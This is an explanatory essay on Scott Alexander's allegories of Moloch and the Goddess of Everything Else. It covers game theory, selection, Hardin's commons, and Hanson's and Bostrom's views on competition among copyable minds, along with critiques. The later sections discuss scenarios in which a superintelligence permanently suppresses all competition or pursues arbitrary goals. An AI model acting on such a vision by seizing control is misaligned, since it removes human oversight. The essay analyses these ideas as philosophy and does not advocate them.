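# Moloch and "The Goddess of Everything Else": Scott Alexander's Allegories of Competition and Selection

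## Background: the theory and the mythical figures before 2014

The American psychiatrist and blogger who writes as Scott Alexander published the essay *Meditations on Moloch* on July 30, 2014 and the short story *The Goddess of Everything Else* on August 17, 2015, both on his blog Slate Star Codex. In the essay, Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, stands for competition that makes people give up things they all value and leaves them all worse off. In the story, a Goddess of Cancer orders living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer, and her sister, the Goddess of Everything Else, turns the same drive towards cooperation, art and knowledge. Alexander had studied philosophy before medicine. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Scott Alexander* (2022), he first wrote as "Yvain" on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that the AI theorist Eliezer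 Yudkowsky founded in 2009. *Rat Traps*, an essay in Asterisk, traces this kind of blogging further back, to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that is now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. The readers of these sites call themselves rationalists. Many of them knew some economics and evolutionary biology and worried about AI, so Alexander could rely on ideas that most new readers will need explained.

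### Games and selection

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950. A set of choices, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This makes the equilibrium stable, but every player may still detest it.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the best-known example in 1950, and their colleague Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave it the name "prisoner's dilemma". In Tucker's story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and testifying counts as defecting. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff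 comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting pays better in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A promise to cooperate does not change the outcome, because each player still gains by breaking it. A fine of more than 2 points for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Playing repeatedly with the same partner sometimes helps too, because the partner can respond to a defection in later rounds.

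A coordination game has more than one equilibrium, and the players can be stuck in a bad one. For example, two workshops that make parts for the same machine must each choose between inch and metric sizes.

| | B uses metric | B uses inches |
|---|---|---|
| A uses metric | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| A uses inches | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both workshops use inches, neither gains by switching alone, because the parts would no longer fit and the payoff would drop from 2 to 0. If both use metric, neither wants to switch alone either. A trustworthy promise can be enough to move them from inches to metric. Once each workshop believes that the other will switch on Monday, it is in its own interest to switch too, and nobody has to police the agreement. People stuck in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement, though the two situations can feel identical to the people in them.

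Both games have players who choose. Selection needs no one to choose anything. It is the spread of variants that survive or reproduce more, and it occurs wherever things differ, pass on their differences to successors, and leave more or fewer successors because of them. Genes meet these conditions. Customs and business practices meet them more loosely. The geneticist George Price wrote the general bookkeeping for it in 1970:

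Δz̄ = cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the amount of some trait in an individual, w is the individual's number of offspring, and z̄ and w̄ are the population averages. The covariance in the first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term, an average over the population, covers any change in the trait between parent and child. If 1 per cent of a population carries a trait that brings 10 per cent more offspring, and the children copy their parents exactly, the last term is zero and the share of carriers rises to about 1.1 per cent in the next generation. The carriers make up about half of the population after 48 generations and about 99 per cent after 96.

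The equation does not guarantee that the population does better as a result. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are numbers of offspring, and individuals who always cooperate or always defect meet at random. If a share p of them cooperates, a cooperator averages 3p offspring and a defector 1 + 4p. Defectors average more at every value of p, so they spread until no cooperators are left, and the population's average falls from 3, when everyone cooperates, to 1. Cooperators can win, however, if they meet one another more often than they would by chance.

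### The commons, on Earth and beyond it

The ecologist Garrett Hardin brought the game and the selection argument together in "The Tragedy of the Commons", an article in *Science* in 1968. In his example, a herder who adds an animal to a pasture open to all keeps all the proceeds but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but does 2 worth of damage to the grass, spread evenly. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.2, so she adds the cow. When all ten do so, each gains 1 and loses 2, which makes this a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. Hardin's own figures were a gain of nearly 1 and a total loss of 1, which would leave the village about where it started. The story only works if the damage exceeds the gain.

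Hardin's main subject was the birth rate. He thought that parents in a welfare state did not bear the full cost of their children, so each couple had the same incentive as the herder. He argued that appeals to conscience would make matters worse over time. People who respond to the appeal have fewer children than people who ignore it, and if the disposition to respond runs in families, by genes or by upbringing, each generation will contain fewer responsive people than the last, until the disposition disappears. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", by which he meant applying something like taxes and parking fines to having children.

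Birth rates since Hardin wrote have not supported his application of the argument to population. Women worldwide had about five children each then and have little more than two now, and outside China most of that fall came without coercion. A defender of Hardin can fairly reply that selection takes many generations and that half a century is only two or three, but this makes the argument useless as a guide to policy on any ordinary timescale. Hardin's example of the pasture has also held up badly. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described villages that had kept shared land in good order for centuries. In Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, a rule of 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the *unmanaged* commons. This is a large concession, because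 the villagers of Törbel managed their pasture without a king or private fields, relying on a rule and on neighbours who watched each other.

In his 1998 working paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons", Hanson applied the problem of the commons to interstellar colonization. He asked what could be known about colonists whose technology and tastes are unknown, and argued that their tastes would stop mattering at the frontier. In his model, colonists land at a star, use its resources, and launch new ships, or "seeds". Some stay to enjoy the place, while others leave early, fly fast and put as much as they can into the next launch. Since nothing travels faster than light, those who linger cannot catch up, and after enough hops the leading edge consists of descendants of those who hurried. An observer could therefore predict behaviour at the edge from what spreads fastest, without knowing what any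 founder wanted. As the title suggests, when no one owns the stars ahead, colonists have reason to burn through them for speed. The model describes a frontier that nobody governs, and explains much less about life behind it, where the slow colonists live.

Hanson's 2009 blog post "This Is the Dream Time" applied the same reasoning to the present. Hanson observed that for most of history, population grew about as fast as wealth, and most people lived near subsistence. For a couple of centuries wealth has grown much faster, and people in rich countries can hold beliefs and pursue habits that do nothing for their survival or their number of descendants. He expected the distant future to look more like the distant past. Growth has to slow eventually, because an economy that expanded by 2 per cent a year for ten thousand years would be about 10^86 times its present size, and the observable universe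 holds only some 10^80 atoms. Population could then catch up, and selection would again weed out habits that reduce survival or reproduction. Hanson wrote calmly about this crowded, frugal and well-adapted future and did not present it as a horror, a point on which Alexander later disagreed with him.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom challenged the belief that evolution tends towards higher and more valuable forms of life, and described two ways it might go horribly wrong. Both begin with uploads, human minds that run as software and can copy and edit themselves. In the first, uploads outsource parts of their thinking to standard programs that do the job better, perhaps starting with arithmetic and later including planning and judgement. If consciousness requires a single mind to do these things together, such an economy could be productive and highly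 intelligent without containing anyone who feels anything. In the second, uploads stay conscious but lose their pastimes. Bostrom suggested that humour, music, dancing and long conversation had survived in human evolution partly as displays, because only a healthy and clever person could do them well. An upload could prove its quality more easily by opening its code to inspection. Uploads that still spent time on dancing would then get less work done and make fewer copies of themselves.

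Bostrom did not claim that this would happen. It would happen only if a taste for music were a disadvantage in the competition, minds passed that taste or its absence on to their copies, and no one could change the rules. Bostrom addressed the last condition. He thought the remedy might have to be a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could tax or restrict the leaner minds and so decide what evolution favours. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI, and this breadth makes the idea hard to evaluate, though easy to agree with.

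Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in the same month as Alexander's essay, returns to the subject in a chapter on multipolar scenarios, futures in which many powerful agents compete after the arrival of machine intelligence. He compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, once tractors and cars did their work for less. He then considered digital workers, which an employer can copy in minutes. The employer will keep making copies as long as another one earns more than its hardware and electricity cost, so wages fall to that cost. This is the economist Thomas Malthus's old argument that population grows until it uses up any surplus, but without the twenty years it takes to raise a child. Bostrom called the worst version, technological marvels with no conscious being to enjoy them, "a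 Disneyland without children."

### Moloch before Alexander

Hardin, Hanson and Bostrom made their arguments without invoking a demon. Hardin defined tragedy, using the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's phrase, as the "remorseless working of things", which involves no villain. Alexander's demon, Moloch, comes from scripture, and he found it through the work of a philosopher and a poet.

The Hebrew Bible condemns the burning of children as offerings to Moloch, or Molech. Leviticus prescribes death for any Israelite who gives a child to him, and the Second Book of Kings tells how King Josiah defiled the site near Jerusalem where parents made their sons and daughters pass through the fire. It is uncertain whether anyone ever worshipped a god of that name. In 1935 the scholar Otto Eissfeldt argued from Carthaginian inscriptions that the word meant a kind of offering, and that later readers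 had mistaken it for the name of a god. The popular idea that Moloch grants victory in exchange for a child owes much to the Greek historian Diodorus. He reported that the Carthaginians, with an enemy army at their walls in 310 BC, burned two hundred children of noble families to a god he called Kronos, whom later tradition merged with Moloch.

In his 1903 essay "A Free Man's Worship", Bertrand Russell made Moloch's name a general term. People who feel helpless before nature, he wrote, sacrifice what is most precious to them in the hope that the gods will ask for no more. He called every such creed the religion of Moloch, and its essence "the cringing submission of the slave". The name here stands for the worship of power for its own sake. Russell saw the same attitude in his own time, in militarism and in people who based morality on the struggle for survival and assumed that whoever survived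 must be the best. He thought the universe would eventually crush humanity and all its works, and that people had to live with its laws until then. But they could refuse to admire it and go on judging the world by their own ideals.

In Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", Moloch encompasses money, factories, prisons, governments, bombs and the human mind. The poem, which Ginsberg first read in public in San Francisco in 1955, opens with a long lament for friends whom madness, drugs and poverty had destroyed. In Part II, Ginsberg asks what did this to them and answers by repeating Moloch's name, each time with a new attribute. He said that the idea came to him under peyote, when the front of a San Francisco hotel turned into a monstrous face. He also credited Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*, in which a factory machine becomes Moloch and swallows its workers. The blogger niplav (2019) includes Moloch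 in a short list of the gods that rationalist writers like to invoke, and represents him by a line of the poem: "Moloch whose buildings are judgment! Moloch the vast stone of war!"

Many readers take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism, and much of the imagery fits. But that reading does not fully account for the lines in which Moloch enters Ginsberg's own soul early and people break their backs lifting Moloch to heaven, with no tyrant forcing them. A reader who knows the prisoner's dilemma can find it in the poem, as Alexander did, though Ginsberg was describing an experience and did not explain who gains from what. Ginsberg responds by leaving Moloch ("whom I abandon") for love, madness and friendship. He is partly reconciled with Moloch in the "Footnote to Howl", which declares everything holy, including the angel in Moloch. An economist would object that one poet's departure does not change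 the system.

### Azathoth, Cthulhu and Gnon

The rationalists' habit of naming processes after gods took most of its style from H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer whose gods are vast, ancient and indifferent to human beings. Yudkowsky set the pattern in "An Alien God", a 2007 post about natural selection. He argued that the purpose people see everywhere in nature resulted from past reproduction. A single designer would hardly have made both the rabbit's legs, which suit running, and the fox's teeth, which suit eating rabbits. A competent designer would not have put the wiring of the human eye in front of the cells that detect light, or let old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. Selection explains these features. Genes that helped rabbits escape became common among rabbits, genes that helped foxes catch them became common among foxes, and no process balanced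 the interests of the two species. Old elephants run out of teeth because more teeth after breeding age would do little to increase the number of their offspring.

Yudkowsky joked that Darwin had in a sense discovered the creator, but nobody recognised it because it had no mind and loved no one. If evolution were a god, it would be Lovecraft's Azathoth, the blind idiot at the centre of the universe. niplav makes the same point by placing Price's equation under the name Azathoth. The comparison is meant to discourage personification. People who hear that evolution "designed" them tend to suppose that it had their welfare, or at least their species' survival, in view, and this is harder to suppose of a god that cannot think. Yudkowsky wanted people to understand evolution, but he denied it any authority over what they ought to value. He also saw that it had somehow produced creatures who love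 each other, and he took up that puzzle in "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow" (2008), which Alexander refers readers to at the start of *The Goddess of Everything Else*.

Another circle of bloggers, the neoreactionaries, used Lovecraft to write about politics. They rejected democracy and equality and wanted to return to some form of authoritarian rule. Their founding writer, the programmer Curtis Yarvin, wrote in 2009 under the name Mencius Moldbug that "Cthulhu may swim slowly. But he only swims left." Cthulhu, a sea monster in Lovecraft's fiction, here stands for the drift of opinion in democracies, which Yarvin believed had moved left for centuries regardless of who won elections. He wanted to reverse it. His claim is hard to test because whoever makes it also decides which changes count as left.

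Gnon comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who had written since the 1990s about capital and technology as forces escaping human control, a prospect he welcomed. The name reverses the initials of "Nature or Nature's God", adapted from the phrase "Nature and of Nature's God" in the American Declaration of Independence. Replacing "and" with "or" let religious and atheist reactionaries set aside their disagreement about whether God exists and agree that reality has laws and that societies which break them suffer for it. "Gnon is no less than reality, whatever else is believed," Land wrote in "The Cult of Gnon" (2013). Eruditorum Press' *A Brief Magical Ritual to Neuter the Alt-Right* (2016), a hostile parody, calls Gnon a "horror-God of immanent reality", immanent meaning that nothing stands above or outside it.

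Land linked Gnon to Rudyard Kipling's poem "The Gods of the Copybook Headings" (1919). Copybook headings were proverbs that British schoolchildren copied out to practise their handwriting. In the poem, people keep abandoning them for the promises of the Gods of the Market Place, who offer peace without arms and plenty without work. Each time, disaster follows and the old maxims return, such as "If you don't work you die". Land, like Kipling, wanted his gods obeyed. Gnon covers much the same processes as Hardin and Bostrom described: selection, war and economic competition. But Land's advice was the reverse of Bostrom's. Bostrom looked for an authority that could change what evolution favours, while Land thought that a society which shielded its members from selection would eventually collapse as a result.

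It is true that a state that cannot feed or defend itself will not last, whatever its ideals. But a century earlier Russell had called the step from "this survives" to "this should be obeyed" the religion of Moloch, and Land needed a reason to take it. He gave one in a 2013 post against the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom had named the year before. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about paper clips. Land argued that every goal found in nature began as a means to survival or power and then became an end in itself, and that a mind free to improve itself would pursue the growth of its own intelligence and drop arbitrary aims. If he is right, whatever wins the competition will at least be intelligent and intent on becoming more so, which Land valued above human comfort. If Yudkowsky and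 Bostrom are right, the winner could have almost any goal. Land's account of where goals came from, even if it is correct, does not settle the matter, because an engineer can give a machine a goal that none of its ancestors needed to survive.

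## July 2014: the argument of "Meditations on Moloch"

Alexander broke up the essay with lines from "Howl", a vision in Las Vegas and several monsters out of Lovecraft. Underneath them is an argument with a definite order:

1. Several people, firms, states or organisms compete for some X, such as profit, votes or territory.
2. A chance arises to get more X by giving up something else that they value.
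3. Those who take the chance prosper. Those who refuse lose ground until they give in or die out.
4. Once everyone who remains has made the sacrifice, they stand where they stood before relative to one another, and the thing they valued is gone.
5. New chances arise, and this repeats until there is nothing left that anyone could trade for X.
6. Four restraints have so far kept the process from finishing: excess resources, physical limits, utility maximization and coordination.
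7. Technology will weaken or remove all four.
8. No community can save itself by withdrawing, because outsiders will go on competing with it.
9. Only a single power over everything, acting on human values, can therefore end the process. A superintelligent machine could be that power.

Two of his examples illustrate the first four steps. On an island where rats live well and compose works of art, their numbers grow until food runs short. Some rats give up art to spend more time foraging. They starve slightly less often than the artists, so over many generations the artists disappear. Any rats that took up art again would soon die out too. The steps can also work without anyone dying. Suppose ten families with similar incomes want the five houses near a good school, and the five with the most money get them. If a second parent in every family takes a job and all incomes double, the same five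 families get the same houses at a higher price. All ten families have lost time with their children, and any family that went back to one income would have the least money of the ten.

Alexander gives fourteen examples and divides them by how fierce the competition is. In the first ten, which include sweatshops, arms races and cancer, anyone who keeps a value that others give up to compete is eliminated, and the remaining competitors end up at subsistence. In the last four (education, science, corporate welfare and the American Congress), something outside the competition, usually social stigma, keeps competitors from falling that far, but there is still waste that nobody can end alone. For example, a journal that switched alone to publishing negative results would look dull beside its rivals, so research stays less reliable than scientists would like.

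The prediction of disaster rests on the intense kind, since a bad situation can persist without getting worse. People also escape bad situations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), noted that scientists were working together against poor statistical methods, and that most governments hand out fairly small amounts of corporate welfare. Scientific standards can rise gradually without everyone switching at once, because a researcher can praise colleagues who are slightly stricter than average with little risk to her own career.

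### The river and the casino

The essay's main image for step 3 is a river. Water flows downhill, so anyone who knows the terrain can predict a river's course before the first rain falls. Alexander argues that anyone who knows a society's incentives can likewise predict its institutions. Nobody designed those institutions for justice, just as nobody laid out the river for beauty or navigation. People can dig canals, and they can change incentives, but only when they have an incentive to do so. He uses this to explain why it is so easy to think up a better world than the real one. He gives mundane examples of changes that hardly anyone would object to but that don't happen, such as halving the size of every army or making hospitals' record systems able to exchange files.

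The image makes incentives look more decisive than they are. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a point-by-point reply posted on the blog Nintil in late 2015 by its pseudonymous author, Artir, points out that if incentives alone determined behavior, people with the same incentives would behave alike everywhere. Artir doubted that Liberia would become a Nordic country if it adopted Finland's incentives. People's beliefs about fairness also shape what they do, and rulers who offend those beliefs badly enough face revolts.

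Alexander then describes standing on top of a Las Vegas tower at night, thinking it was glorious that people could create such a place and shameful that they had. He could think of no philosophy that would endorse indoor replicas of Venice and Rome, stocked with albino tigers, in the middle of a desert. He argues that the casinos exist because the brain's reward circuits make some slightly bad bets feel like slightly good ones, gambling laws are uneven, and gamblers and investors converge on one place because each expects the others to go there. A planner with a god's-eye view who noticed the quirk in the reward circuits would teach people to beware of it, but an entrepreneur would exploit it by building Caesar's Palace.

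The Las Vegas passage is the most memorable in the essay, but it fits the argument rather badly because the casino owners did not start with a shared value and compete it away. Artir classes Las Vegas under the flaws of human biology, separately from bad incentives, and adds that a utilitarian would have trouble condemning it, since many visitors enjoy losing their money. The passage does show that a business can thrive by serving an impulse its customers would reject on reflection, which matters for the third of the four restraints.

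### Four restraints

If competition keeps making life worse, life should have become as bad as it can get long ago. Alexander gives four reasons why it has not, three of which he calls bad and one good.

Excess resources are one of the bad reasons. Food is scarce on the deep ocean floor, but occasionally a dead whale sinks to the bottom, and the first animals to find it have more than they can eat. They multiply and others arrive, until the whale is gone and food is scarce again. Alexander thinks humanity is living in a similar period of temporary abundance, which is why Hanson's dream time has room for music, philosophy and love.

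Alexander next discusses physical limits, using slavery as his example. Slaves denied food and sleep to cut costs would soon be unable to work, so cruelty becomes unprofitable before it reaches the worst an owner could imagine. Alexander draws on the historian John Moes, who wrote that ancient owners often paid slaves wages or shared profits with them and let them buy their freedom. An owner cannot easily tell whether someone doing complicated work is slacking, and whipping cannot make an enslaved philosopher produce a theory of the good. Moes regarded the whips and chains of the American South as an aberration, probably an inefficient one, that racist officials kept in place.

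Artir, writing on Nintil, disputes the history. The economic historian Robert Fogel found that Southern slavery was efficient, and Artir took this to be the prevailing view among specialists. If Fogel was right, the example fails and the essay's outlook becomes darker, because physical limits did not stop a brutal system from making money. Ending it took coordination backed by an army, through a war and a constitutional amendment.

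Alexander uses "utility maximization" to mean that some competitions reward people for giving others what they want. A firm wins partly by pleasing customers and a politician partly by pleasing voters. He imagines a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that would sacrifice anything for a small advantage. If the coffee gets too bad, Americans will not buy it, and if wages fall too far, Ethiopians will not work there. He then describes cases in which these limits fail. A new pesticide raises the yield and makes drinkers ill, but they do not know about it. A baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job. A robot picks coffee more cheaply than any person. Or the plantation destroys the habitat of a rare bird, which matters to neither the customers nor the workers. In each case the owner can sacrifice something people care about, and must do so if competition is fierce enough, however kind he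 is. Democracy has the same weakness. Shorter prison terms might be good policy, but a politician who supports them will be blamed when one released prisoner kills someone.

Artir has an answer to each of these. Independent laboratories would find the pesticide and customers would sue. Shoppers who cared about the pickers could pay extra for hand-picked coffee. Property rights and environmental law would protect the bird. Some of these would work, and consumers have paid for such labels. But lawsuits, certification schemes and environmental laws are all enforceable agreements, which belong to the fourth restraint, so Artir's defence of the third restraint depends on the fourth.

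Coordination is the good reason. "The opposite of a trap is a garden," Alexander writes, meaning a place where a single gardener decides what grows. His chief example is government, which can order polluters to stop and, by keeping a monopoly on force, prevents arms races among its citizens. At its simplest, government consists of agreements and a way of enforcing them, and many other arrangements have both. Students who shun cheats have a rule and a penalty, and so do guilds, religions, friendships and criminal gangs. But the people who run these institutions also compete for office, money and status, so the institutions can fall into traps of their own.

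### The monarch and his generals

The United States deals with that difficulty through a constitution, several levels of government, and branches that check one another. Saudi Arabia, as Alexander puts it, has one man in charge of everything. Alexander thinks people dismiss the case for monarchy unfairly. He calls a monarch "an unincentivized incentivizer." A monarch has already won every competition, so no competition can influence his decisions, and he can set the incentives for everyone else. But the country then depends on one person's whims. Alexander's example is the emperor Caligula.

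He therefore sees a trade-off. Central power allows coordination but risks a Stalin, while freedom from it leaves people in every trap that competition can produce. He says that libertarians argue well for one side and monarchists for the other, and that the problem is really hard. In 2015 the sentence still had "neoreactionaries" instead of "monarchists", as Nintil's quotation of it shows.

Almost every critic has objected to the monarch, with reason, since no king has ever won all competitions. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), asks why ancient Egypt did not grow until it ruled the world, given that each conquest paid for more troops. He answers that a pharaoh cannot conquer a province in person. He has to send a general, who may decide to take the throne, and then appoint officials, who may keep the taxes. Economists call this the principal-agent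 problem, in which the person who does the work has different aims from the person who ordered it.

*The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, builds a theory of politics on this dependence, and several of the essay's readers have compared the two. It argues that every ruler must keep some group of supporters content, and that dictators and elected leaders differ mainly in the size of that group. A ruler with 100 million to spend who needs only 100 generals and officials can give each of them a million. A ruler who needs ten million voters could give each of them only 10, and will win more support by building roads. So the autocrat does have incentives, and they favour bribing a few people at everyone else's expense. A rival who promises the generals more can start a race to the bottom within the regime.

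Artir adds that monarchs also compete with one another. A king whose neighbour cuts taxes to attract business faces the same choice as an elected government. Only a monarch of the whole world would escape this competition. The objections don't refute the trade-off, since strong central power can still impose rules that no one would adopt alone. But they remove the one existing example of someone outside the competition, and Alexander needs such a figure at the end of his argument.

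### What technology does to the restraints

Alexander returns to the river with a joke from the *Apocrypha Discordia*, a scripture of the parody religion Discordianism: time flows downhill like a river, and it would be wise to be somewhere else when it reaches the sea. He takes the joke literally. Step 2 requires a chance to trade a value for an advantage, and new technology creates more such chances. For example, a nuclear arms race was not possible before nuclear weapons were invented.

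Physical limits are the easiest to remove. A slave owner who must let his slaves eat and sleep can give them Soylent, a bottled meal, and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. He can track runaways by GPS and treat stress with Valium, or he can replace the slaves with robots.

Human reproduction is another limit, which the essay illustrates with the Quiverfull movement, Christians who believe that God wants them to have as many children as possible. They calculate that if they start as 2 per cent of the population and have eight children per couple while everyone else has two, they will quadruple in each generation and make up 57 per cent of the population after three. But they admit in one of their articles that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, each generation of adult members would be only 0.8 times the size of the last, and the movement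 would shrink. Bostrom's copyable minds would not face this limit, because a copy does not take nine months of pregnancy to produce and it keeps the convictions of its original.

Once minds can multiply this fast, excess resources disappear too. Artir replied that birth rates in rich countries are below two per woman, so abundance should increase. Hanson answers that averages hide the fast-growing groups. In a passage that *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze* quotes, he points to Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons, who grow much faster than their neighbours, and expects such groups to outgrow the economy "unless strong central controls prevent it". The Quiverfull figures show that this growth depends heavily on whether the children stay in the group. The danger is remote and uncertain for human beings, but it would be neither for minds that copy themselves exactly.

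Utility maximization fails when people no longer have anything to sell. Alexander expects machines to replace workers with an IQ of 80 first, then those with 120, then those with 180. People without wages have little to spend, so firms also lose their reason to please them as customers. A few robot owners might do well for a time. People can still vote, but technology, which for Alexander includes the study of persuasion, makes them easier to manipulate. At the extreme, a ruling party could produce charisma on demand. He compares free speech on the internet to a country where laboratories may legally release any germ they invent and everyone rides the same trains.

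Coordination is a harder case, and Alexander admits that the internet helps people organise. He gives two reasons why this will not be enough. First, people were building ways to trade that no one could trace or stop. These might seem harmless while governments do foolish things, but they would be dangerous once someone wanted to sell a bioweapon. Second, coordination works only if the people coordinating hold more than half the force, and a superintelligence, almost by definition, would hold more than everyone else together.

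### Where the river ends

Alexander describes two possible end points. In Yudkowsky's, a superintelligence uses up everything else in pursuit of some arbitrary goal, usually illustrated by paper clips. In Hanson's, uploaded minds compete with one another and could delete their love of art and even the wish that they still loved it. The essay quotes a verse by Zack Davis about such a mind, which dies because it has kept just enough curiosity to wonder about its situation. Consciousness would be the last thing these minds gave up, as Bostrom had warned.

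These are different disasters. Nothing competes in the world of paper clips because one machine has won, and the harm comes from its goal. Artir rightly complained that the essay had moved from polluting fishermen to paper-clip maximizers as if they were one problem. The emulated minds do follow from steps 1 to 5, but an economy of unconscious workers would not be a catastrophe in itself, since today's machines are unconscious too. It would be a catastrophe if no conscious beings owned it or benefited from it.

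Some people would welcome a higher intelligence that replaced humanity. *Superintelligence* had pointed out that even they could leave the Milky Way to humans, since a machine with the rest of the universe would lose almost nothing. Alexander replies that competition rules out even this concession. The hungry rats would not reserve a corner of the island for artists, because any rat that respected the reserve would lose out to one that ate there.

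### Replies to Land and Franklin

Land advised obeying Gnon, whose laws appear in Kipling's copybook maxims. Alexander replies that "If you don't work you die" is true, but people who work die as well. He argues that obedience may help a society survive a little longer, but the process that rewarded the society will later destroy it. He retells Lovecraft's story "The Other Gods", in which a priest climbs a mountain to see the mild gods of Earth and meets the far worse gods behind them. He thinks Land is wrong to expect Moloch to keep its bargains.

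The podcast Very Bad Wizards asked in its episode on the essay whether Alexander was too friendly to Land. Alexander accepts Land's diagnosis that kindness puts societies at a disadvantage under selection, but he completely rejects Land's advice. He says Land came 99.9 per cent of the way to the truth and missed only the last step, the orthogonality thesis. Readers who doubt the diagnosis will find this praise excessive.

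Warg Franklin, another neoreactionary, wanted to capture Gnon. He named four forces that wear down human values: capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas. In the passages that Nintil reproduces from his essay "Capturing Gnon", he proposes to master them through "a rational theocracy", patriarchy, eugenics, a tightly managed economy and a strong military order, if necessary only within a small walled garden. Alexander calls this the strongest argument for authoritarianism (in 2015 the word was "neoreaction"). He says that he agrees with Franklin perhaps more than he has ever agreed with anyone, but then tells Franklin that he will die anyway.

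His reason is step 8. A walled state can ban dangerous research and tame its markets, but its neighbours will not, and it will still face their armies, diseases, ideas and cheaper goods, and any catastrophe they cause. It can lose, join the race, or spend more and more on the wall. Each choice narrows what is possible inside, until the rulers do whatever survival requires, which is what they built the wall to avoid. A third neoreactionary, Hurlock, had attacked Franklin from the opposite position and recommended submission to Gnon. Alexander considers this worse than Franklin's plan, because any good things the process has produced were accidents that can't be relied on to happen again.

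### The gardener

The remaining option for Alexander is a garden that covers the entire universe, with a gardener who acts on human values. He takes from Bostrom the idea that a machine could be this gardener. If people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it can build a better one still, and so on, perhaps very quickly. Several such machines at once would be a disaster, since they would compete. But the process might be so fast that the first machine to start would be far ahead of all the others and could permanently suppress competition, including competition for its own position. Alexander thinks people are going to give something this power, or lift it to heaven in Ginsberg's phrase, and need to make sure that it is on their side.

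Alexander calls this god Elua, after the figure in Carey's novels, and makes him the god of flowers, free love, art, science and philosophy. In the essay, the other gods think Elua is weak because he commands no monsters, but he has survived, and his enemies keep meeting with accidents. Moloch always offers people power in return for what they love most. Someone will accept as long as the offer is open, so people have to close it, and only another god can do that. Alexander answers the charge of hubris by saying that it would be more arrogant to expect the universe to care about human beings, bargain with them, or leave their garden alone.

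### Three places where the argument can fail

Step 5 holds only for values that put a competitor at a disadvantage and that it can function without, and some values may not meet both conditions. A political party can replace much of its substance with appearance, but it has to keep a minimum if some voters insist on substance. Friendship and fairness help groups stay together, and Millidge argues that competition produced them for this reason. Consciousness may be impossible to remove. Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), considers it an open question whether any mind that can model itself and the world would be conscious.

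Carlsmith, a philosopher, also states the worry behind the essay better than the essay does. If two things differ at all, and a strong process pushes towards one of them, they will tend to diverge. For example, a machine might cooperate with machines of equal power and care nothing for the weak. Elua's long survival is relevant evidence, but Alexander says that no one knows how he does it. It could be due to the four restraints, in which case Elua is in danger, or to the usefulness of kindness in a fight, in which case he needs less help.

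The restraints must also fail together, because coordination can prevent disaster even if the other three fail. A law against copying minds without limit would bring back both the physical limit and the surplus. Alexander partly concedes this when he says that copying leads to subsistence unless everyone can agree to ban it. Step 7 therefore depends on coordination failing, and his argument that it will fail is weak. The point about holding more than half the force applies to a single superintelligence, which is not a competition. Untraceable markets are a serious problem, but hardly enough to defeat every future government. Carlsmith is optimistic about many of these cases, because nobody wants the wasteful outcome and better technology should make promises more credible.

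Whether a universal gardener is the only way out depends on which problem it is meant to solve, and Carlsmith says the essay does not adequately separate two problems. In an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement they trust is enough. The other problem is that some values are inherently at a disadvantage. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, and no one could talk them out of it, because that is what they want. An agreement would not stop them, so someone has to prevent them from arising or growing strong. Carlsmith reluctantly accepts that this requires a good deal of control, but a ban on making locusts involves much less control than a gardener who decides where everything goes.

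Artir proposed many overlapping institutions in place of one ruler. For instance, polluting fishermen could sign a contract to buy filters that binds them only if everybody signs, and let a court fine anyone who breaks it. This resembles what Ostrom found in Törbel, and it suits most of the essay's everyday examples. Artir admitted he had no solution for emulated minds or a hostile superintelligence, the cases for which Alexander wanted the gardener.

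A machine would at least be a better monarch than a king. Millidge points out that an AI doesn't need to trust a general, because it can send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact. Over interstellar distances the copies could still drift apart, and he compares a part that begins to reproduce for its own benefit to a cancer. The wall also becomes a problem again if other civilisations exist, because a gardener who rules everything descended from Earth is then only Franklin's state on a larger scale, and step 8 applies to it. When a listener raised this with Carlsmith, he agreed that a restrained civilisation would lose to a fully grown power-seeking one, but said his best guess was that life is too rare for the two to meet.

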